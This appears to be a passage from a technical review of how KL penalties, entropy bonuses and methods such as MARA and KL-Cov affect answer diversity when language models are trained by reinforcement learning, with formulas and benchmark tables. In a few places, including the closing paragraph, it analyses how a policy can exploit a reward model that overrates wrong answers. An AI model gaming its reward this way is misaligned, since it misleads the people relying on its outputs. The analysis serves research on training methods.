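Tests that remove parts of each method suggest that being able to reduce the pressure for entropy matters more than the exact choice of tokens. SIREN's squared penalty alone raised the majority-vote score to 52.3, providing more than half of the total gain. Without the penalty, the score fell to 44.3 and single-answer accuracy to 30.6, because entropy still rose too far even at a coefficient of 0.0001. For AER, either restricting the bonus to hard questions or controlling the overall entropy was enough to reach about 53.6.

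The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on how hard the problems are. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several fixed coefficients. Larger ones improved accuracy on competition problems and reduced it on school mathematics, until a coefficient of 0.1 caused a sudden drop on both. When they varied AER's threshold, they got the best average, 55.8, by applying the bonus only to questions where every sampled answer was wrong. On those questions all the rewards are equal, so GRPO's advantages are zero and there is no reward signal for the bonus to compete with. The bonus may then help the model find a first correct answer.

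Results vary widely between set-ups. Cui and colleagues proposed an alternative to the bonus called Clip-Cov, which blocks updates on some of the tokens that reduce entropy most. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-8B's average from 46.0 to 55.0, almost as much as AER did, but when Jiang and colleagues tried it on their model, single-answer accuracy fell from 44.2 to 43.0. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that regularisation should work on individual tokens and that the role of entropy bonuses in language-model training "remains less clear" than in classical reinforcement learning.

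These studies computed rewards by checking final answers, so they do not overturn Çağatan and Akgün's result. They measure whether more randomness helps a model find correct solutions, and Jiang and colleagues removed the KL penalty altogether. With a learned reward model, restricting the entropy bonus to plausible tokens would keep it from rewarding gibberish. The policy could still exploit a reward model that overrates fluent, confident and wrong answers, because every token in such an answer can be plausible.

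## Why diversity can fall even with a KL penalty

A KL penalty protects the variety of a language model's answers only in a narrow sense, and training often loses more variety than the penalised objective requires. The penalty seems better than an entropy bonus for keeping answers varied, because it keeps the model close to a reference policy whose answers are already varied and mostly sensible, while an entropy bonus rewards any kind of randomness, including nonsense.

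### What the optimum does to good answers

In the target distribution, the odds between two answers are their reference odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$, where $\Delta R$ is the difference in their rewards. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues use this ratio to check whether the objective has a diverse solution, and find that it often doesn't.

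A weak KL penalty turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, an answer that scores 0.01 more than another becomes about 22,000 times as likely, if the reference policy gave both equally often. For a gap of 0.1, the factor is about $10^{43}$. A learned reward model can easily produce gaps like these between answers that people would consider equally good.

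When two answers earn the same reward, a KL penalty preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy, however lopsided it is. Suppose two correct answers both earn a reward of 1, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.003. The common answer stays 100 times as likely as the rare one, even if developers lower the penalty's weight, β, to let the policy explore. Adding an entropy bonus with the same weight as the KL penalty would reduce the ratio to 10 to 1, but it would also make rare nonsense more likely.

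When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other has 1.0 and −5.95. The two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. At β = 0.15 the first is 1.3 times as likely as the second, and at β = 0.1 the second is 1.8 times as likely as the first. At β = 0.01 the second is about 10 billion times as likely, so both answers keep an appreciable probability only within a fairly narrow range of β.

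The argument about ties explains less than the paper's title suggests. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, the exact optimum never makes a correct answer less likely than it was under the reference policy. In the example, if all the other answers are wrong, the probability of the rare correct answer rises from 0.3% to about 1% as β approaches zero. Researchers often measure diversity by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. At the exact optimum, pass@k on a training question is therefore never below the reference policy's. A fall in pass@k must have another cause, such as imperfect optimisation or side effects on questions outside the training set.

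### Changing the reward so that good answers tie

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the algorithm picks the one that the reference policy finds most likely, called the anchor $z$. It then replaces the reward of every good answer $y$ with

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

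and leaves the other rewards alone. In the formula for the target, the extra reward exactly cancels the reference policy's preference, so all good answers end up equally likely.

The change to the reward can be tiny, since for the two answers at 100 to 1, the rare one needs only 0.0046 of extra reward when β = 0.001. But the bonus is proportional to β, so MARA has no effect in recipes that drop the KL penalty.

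Subtracting the usual KL charge from the new reward shows what MARA does:

$$\bar R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=R(z)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\beta\log\pi(y).$$

The first two terms on the right are the same for every good answer, and the last is an entropy bonus. MARA therefore rewards randomness only among good answers, which avoids much of the trouble with rewarding it across a whole vocabulary.

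In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter model earned full reward for outputting either 1 or 2. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

The optimal policy would have kept both numbers in their original proportions, so the ordinary runs lost more diversity than the formula predicts. The penalty was probably too weak to keep the policy near that optimum. If two answers start out equally likely, eliminating one lowers the objective by only β log 2, or 0.0007 at β = 0.001. Chance differences in which answers the policy samples can easily outweigh this penalty.

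GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on a learned reward and evaluated it with a different reward model. In this experiment, MARA modified the RLOO algorithm. "Distinct answers" is the number of functionally different responses to a prompt.

| Method | Separate reward model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
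| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA's forward-KL version gave clearly more distinct answers than RLOO. The reverse-KL version's advantage on that measure was 0.26, about the size of the standard error. Semantic diversity fell under every method, so MARA did not restore the starting model's full range.

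The third test used models that write molecules as strings, a task in which chemists want many different candidates. MARA produced 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, though most of these differences were within the variation between runs. The number of structurally distinct groups of molecules did not consistently rise. This fits the theory, because MARA equalises probability across individual strings, so two near-identical molecules count as two answers.

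### How training uses up entropy

The target distribution describes only the policy at the end of training. To study how diversity falls during training, Cui and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the models' total fall in entropy and 76% of their gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

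Accuracy on held-out problems closely followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $H$ is the average entropy per token and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and dataset. The quantity $e^H$ is the effective number of tokens among which the policy chooses, so accuracy rose in a straight line as that number fell towards 1. At zero entropy, the formula gives a ceiling of $b-a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted final accuracy 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding. Changing the algorithm did not change the curve.

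Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for reward. The fit alone doesn't show that the policy lost any good answers, because eliminating wrong answers also lowers entropy. In Dymetman's five-answer example, entropy falls from 1.57 to 1.05 when the policy drops only the wrong answers. Cui and colleagues also say the relationship may not be universal, since different patterns appeared in studies with other models or with data from other policies.

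Their explanation for the decline is more general than the fitted curve. In a softmax policy, a small change $\Delta z$ in the actions' scores changes entropy by approximately $-\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi,\Delta z)$. Under natural policy gradient, an idealised algorithm that updates each score in proportion to its advantage $A$, this becomes

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\big),$$

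where η is the step size. Entropy falls when likely actions have high advantages and rises when unlikely actions do.

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If only the most common answer is correct, the covariance is 0.23 and entropy falls. If only the rarest is correct, the covariance is −0.14 and entropy rises. A competent model is usually more accurate when it is confident, so training mostly lowers entropy. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the fall in entropy. It was largest on easy questions.

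Ordinary policy gradient multiplies each action's advantage by the action's probability. In Sinha and colleagues' equation, this factor made common answers grow faster than equally good rare ones. Under natural policy gradient, which lacks this factor, equally good answers would keep their proportions.

The same equation shows why a weak KL penalty does little to stop the decline. The penalty subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each advantage. At β = 0.001, the log-ratio must reach 100 to offset an advantage of 0.1, and by then the policy has moved very far from the reference. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty kept entropy steady but reduced accuracy.

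### Restraining a few tokens

A small share of tokens accounts for much of the effect. At the first training step, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Cui and colleagues therefore proposed two methods that act only on high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov ignores the updates from a random selection of them. KL-Cov penalises changes in the policy on the tokens with the highest covariance, the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one. This penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the current batch, so it slows the collapse but does not keep the policy close to the original model.

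The table gives accuracy in per cent. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO, higher clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high. The 32-billion-parameter model gained more, which suggests that it had more useful solutions left to find. The gains are in single-answer accuracy, so they show that keeping entropy up during training helped the policy improve, but not that the final policy gave a wider range of correct answers. Cui and colleagues also found no clear relationship between accuracy and the level at which they held entropy.

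*Two is better than one* (2026) trains a model without answer labels, partly by rewarding it for its own certainty. Entropy collapses when that reward is used alone. The method applies KL-Cov to 2% of tokens and also includes an ordinary KL penalty term towards the original model, since the two penalties serve different purposes.

### Clipping holds back rare tokens

PPO and GRPO include another limit that affects diversity. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, usually 20%, the objective stops rewarding further increases in that batch. The limit is a ratio, so it restricts rare tokens much more than common ones in absolute terms. A token at 1% can rise to about 1.2%, and one at 50% to about 60%. A token at 90% could rise to 100%, because its limit would be 108%.

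A rare but correct token therefore needs at least about 22 batches to go from 1% to 50%, even if every batch raises its probability as much as the limit allows. Raising the limit to 28% reduces this to about 16. This change, called clip-higher, comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. According to Cui and colleagues, the extra updates fall on tokens with slightly negative covariance, and updating those tokens tends to raise entropy.

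In their runs, clip-higher raised entropy and improved accuracy at first, but training then became unstable and accuracy fell. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that the same 28% limit made a Llama model's mathematics training crash. Removing the bias against rare tokens also weakens the protection against sudden bad updates.

### The dispute over forward and reverse KL

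Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. If the target has two peaks and the policy can represent only one, minimising reverse KL fits the policy to one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across both. Many researchers have concluded from this that a forward KL penalty would preserve diversity better.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that a language model can represent many peaks, so minimising either divergence from a diverse target could recover all of them. They also prove that maximising reward with a forward KL penalty is not the same as minimising forward KL from any fixed target. The penalty defines a different optimum, which also keeps tied answers in their reference proportions. If the rare answer in the 100-to-1 pair scored 0.01 more than the common one, then at β = 0.001 it would be 220 times as likely as the common one under reverse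 KL and 32 times as likely under forward KL, which is less extreme but still unbalanced.

Li and colleagues nevertheless found a clear advantage for forward KL. Their method, DPH-RL, samples eight answers to each training question from the starting model. If at least six are correct, or seven for the stronger Qwen models, the question counts as nearly solved. The policy trains for reward on the remaining questions, with no penalty. It trains on the nearly solved ones only to stay close to the starting model, using saved correct answers. With forward KL, this amounts to imitating those answers. Li and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares both policies with their average.

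The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write database queries. The model was trained on the Bird benchmark, and Spider tests it on other databases. The last column averages pass@k over six sets of mathematics problems, which were not part of the training.

| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
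| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, reverse KL preserved pass@16 as well as forward KL did, and better than no penalty, although Li and colleagues argue that reverse KL speeds up the loss of diversity. It fell behind forward KL outside the training domain, where it did no better than GRPO on Spider and worse than GRPO in mathematics. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because the forward-KL runs imitated answers that a checker had confirmed, while reverse KL averages over whatever the policy currently produces, right or wrong.

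Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, reached the opposite conclusion for mathematics. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each direction of KL, using the $k_3$ estimator. Pass@16 averaged 52.4% over six benchmarks with reverse KL and 47.8% with forward KL, although forward KL did better on AIME 2025. They suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than mathematics requires. This was a side experiment on one small model, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

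The two studies also estimated forward KL differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used answers saved from the starting model, so the policy kept training on solutions that it might otherwise have dropped. Yao and colleagues used samples from the current policy. If an answer's probability has fallen from 20% to 0.1%, a group of 16 samples will include it less than 2% of the time. The penalty for dropping that answer is then almost always absent from the estimate and very large when it does appear, so the estimate is least reliable for the answers that the penalty should protect.

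### How GRPO changes the penalty

Yao and colleagues were mainly concerned with how GRPO combines a KL penalty with its rewards. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. They show that, when rewards are 0 or 1, this division changes the objective for each question from the pass rate $p$ to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Its slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 when the model solves a question half the time and about 10 when it solves it 99% of the time.

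The KL penalty isn't scaled the same way, so a coefficient of β acts like β/2 on a half-solved question and β/10 on a nearly solved one, compared with training on ordinary expected reward. The penalty is therefore relatively weak on questions where the model already has many correct answers to lose.

Subtracting the penalty from the reward before the division causes a different problem. If all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from them. After the subtraction, they differ slightly in their KL charges, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns those slight differences into full-sized advantages. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, this version collapsed with all three models they tried. (Shah and colleagues found a penalty in the reward stable, so the collapse probably depends on the normalisation or other details of the set-up.)

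Their alternative, FRPO, computes the GRPO advantage from the reward alone and then subtracts β times the log-ratios of the current token and all later ones. An early token that leads the policy into unfamiliar text is therefore penalised for the log-ratios of that text as well as its own. The table shows their pass@16 results averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty in the loss | FRPO |
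|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 47.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 55.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The usual KL penalty helped the 4B model a great deal but slightly harmed the 30B model, while FRPO did better than training without a penalty at every model size. In these experiments, pass@16 rose well above the starting model's even without a penalty, so reinforcement learning does not always reduce pass@16.

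### The base model has to be capable

A penalty can only preserve abilities that the reference policy already has. Li and colleagues illustrate this with mathematics runs on two models of different strength. The figures are pass@k averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Reverse KL | DPH-RL, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 54.4 |
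| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.4 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

With reverse KL, the stronger Qwen model ended above its starting level, while the weaker Llama model ended well below its own. Even forward KL only brought Llama back to about where it began. The two models differ in training data as well as ability, so this is at most weak evidence that ability explains the difference. In Yao and colleagues' results, the usual penalty helped the 4B model but not the 30B one, so more capable models don't always benefit more.

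A capable model can still lose solutions to hard problems when it is trained with a KL penalty. On AIME 2025, the Qwen model solved 17 of 30 problems at least once in 64 attempts before training. That number fell to 12 after training with reverse KL and to 15 after training with forward KL.

This is probably because on a hard question most of the reference policy's variety consists of wrong answers. If the reference policy solves a question 1% of the time, a KL penalty mostly preserves the wrong answers that make up the other 99%. Saving correct answers doesn't help much either, since eight samples will include one only about 8% of the time. Li and colleagues name this dependence on the base model as a key limitation of their method.

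### Objectives that aim at many answers

If the optimum itself is unbalanced, developers can change the objective. The approaches aim for different distributions over good answers. The table uses the same two correct answers as before, with reference probabilities of 0.30 and 0.003. It gives the odds of the common answer to the rare one at each optimum, both when they score the same and when the rare one scores 0.01 more.

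| Objective | Equal rewards | Rare answer scores 0.01 more |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with reverse KL, β = 0.001 | 100 : 1 | 1 : 220 |
| Reward with forward KL, β = 0.001 | 100 : 1 | 1 : 32 |
| Imitating the reference's correct answers | 100 : 1 | 100 : 1 |
| MARA, both above the threshold | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1.01 |

The third row is a simple form of distribution matching. Developers sample answers from the reference policy, discard the wrong ones and train the policy to imitate the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret methods of this kind, such as STaR and RAFT, as approximately minimising forward KL from a high-reward target. Imitation is unaffected by tiny differences in reward above the threshold, and it penalises the policy for dropping any correct answer in the sample. But it preserves the reference policy's imbalance among correct answers,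 and it can't teach an answer that never appears in the sample.

Inverse probability scaling, Sinha and colleagues' proposal to divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, aims for probabilities proportional to rewards. They also combine it with a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r(o)}{\pi(o)}\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This objective doesn't work if it is maximised exactly as written, because the probabilities in the first term cancel. That leaves the sum of all rewards, which is the same for every policy that can produce every outcome, so the KL term alone would determine the optimum. The method works only if the update treats the scaled reward as a fixed number, as policy-gradient algorithms normally do. Training then increases $\sum_o r(o)\log\pi(o)$, which heavily penalises the policy for dropping any rewarded outcome.

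Sinha and colleagues argue that the KL term is then no longer needed to prevent collapse, and only moves the policy between reward-proportional behaviour and the reference. The two-answer example supports this argument. At β = 0.1, if all other answers earn 0, the common answer gets 55% of the probability and the rare one 45%, compared with a ratio of 100 to 1 under the ordinary objective.

The scaling makes updates noisy, because an outcome with a probability of 0.3% and a reward of 1 counts for 333 when it appears. Making probabilities proportional to reward can also give mediocre answers too much probability. If one answer earns 1 and 100 others earn 0.1 each, the best answer gets only 9% of the probability. MARA avoids this by setting a threshold, but the developer has to choose it. MARA also gives every good text an equal share, which favours answers that can be worded in many ways.

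*SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to increase diversity by removing the KL penalty, weakening it over time or replacing it with another divergence. It concludes that they can raise pass@k but often destabilise training, so that the policy exploits the reward or its single-answer accuracy falls. When Li and colleagues applied their Jensen–Shannon loss to every question instead of only the nearly solved ones, pass@16 on Bird rose from 72.4% to 76.6%, but single-answer accuracy fell from 62.8% to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

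Methods that promote rare answers also rely heavily on the reward being right. A KL penalty suppresses rare answers in the same way whether they are correct or overrated, so removing that effect for high-scoring answers also removes the protection against overrated ones. In the four-answer example, with β = 1 and a threshold of 1, the overrated answer D passes the threshold, so MARA raises its probability from 2.8% to 33%, and the true reward falls from 0.94 to 0.65. At β = 0.1, where the ordinary target gives D 99.6%, MARA does much better because it lowers D's reward to about A's, which limits D to a third of the probability. That limit depends on how many wrong answers pass the threshold. With 100 overrated answers instead of one, MARA would give them a combined 98% of the probability.
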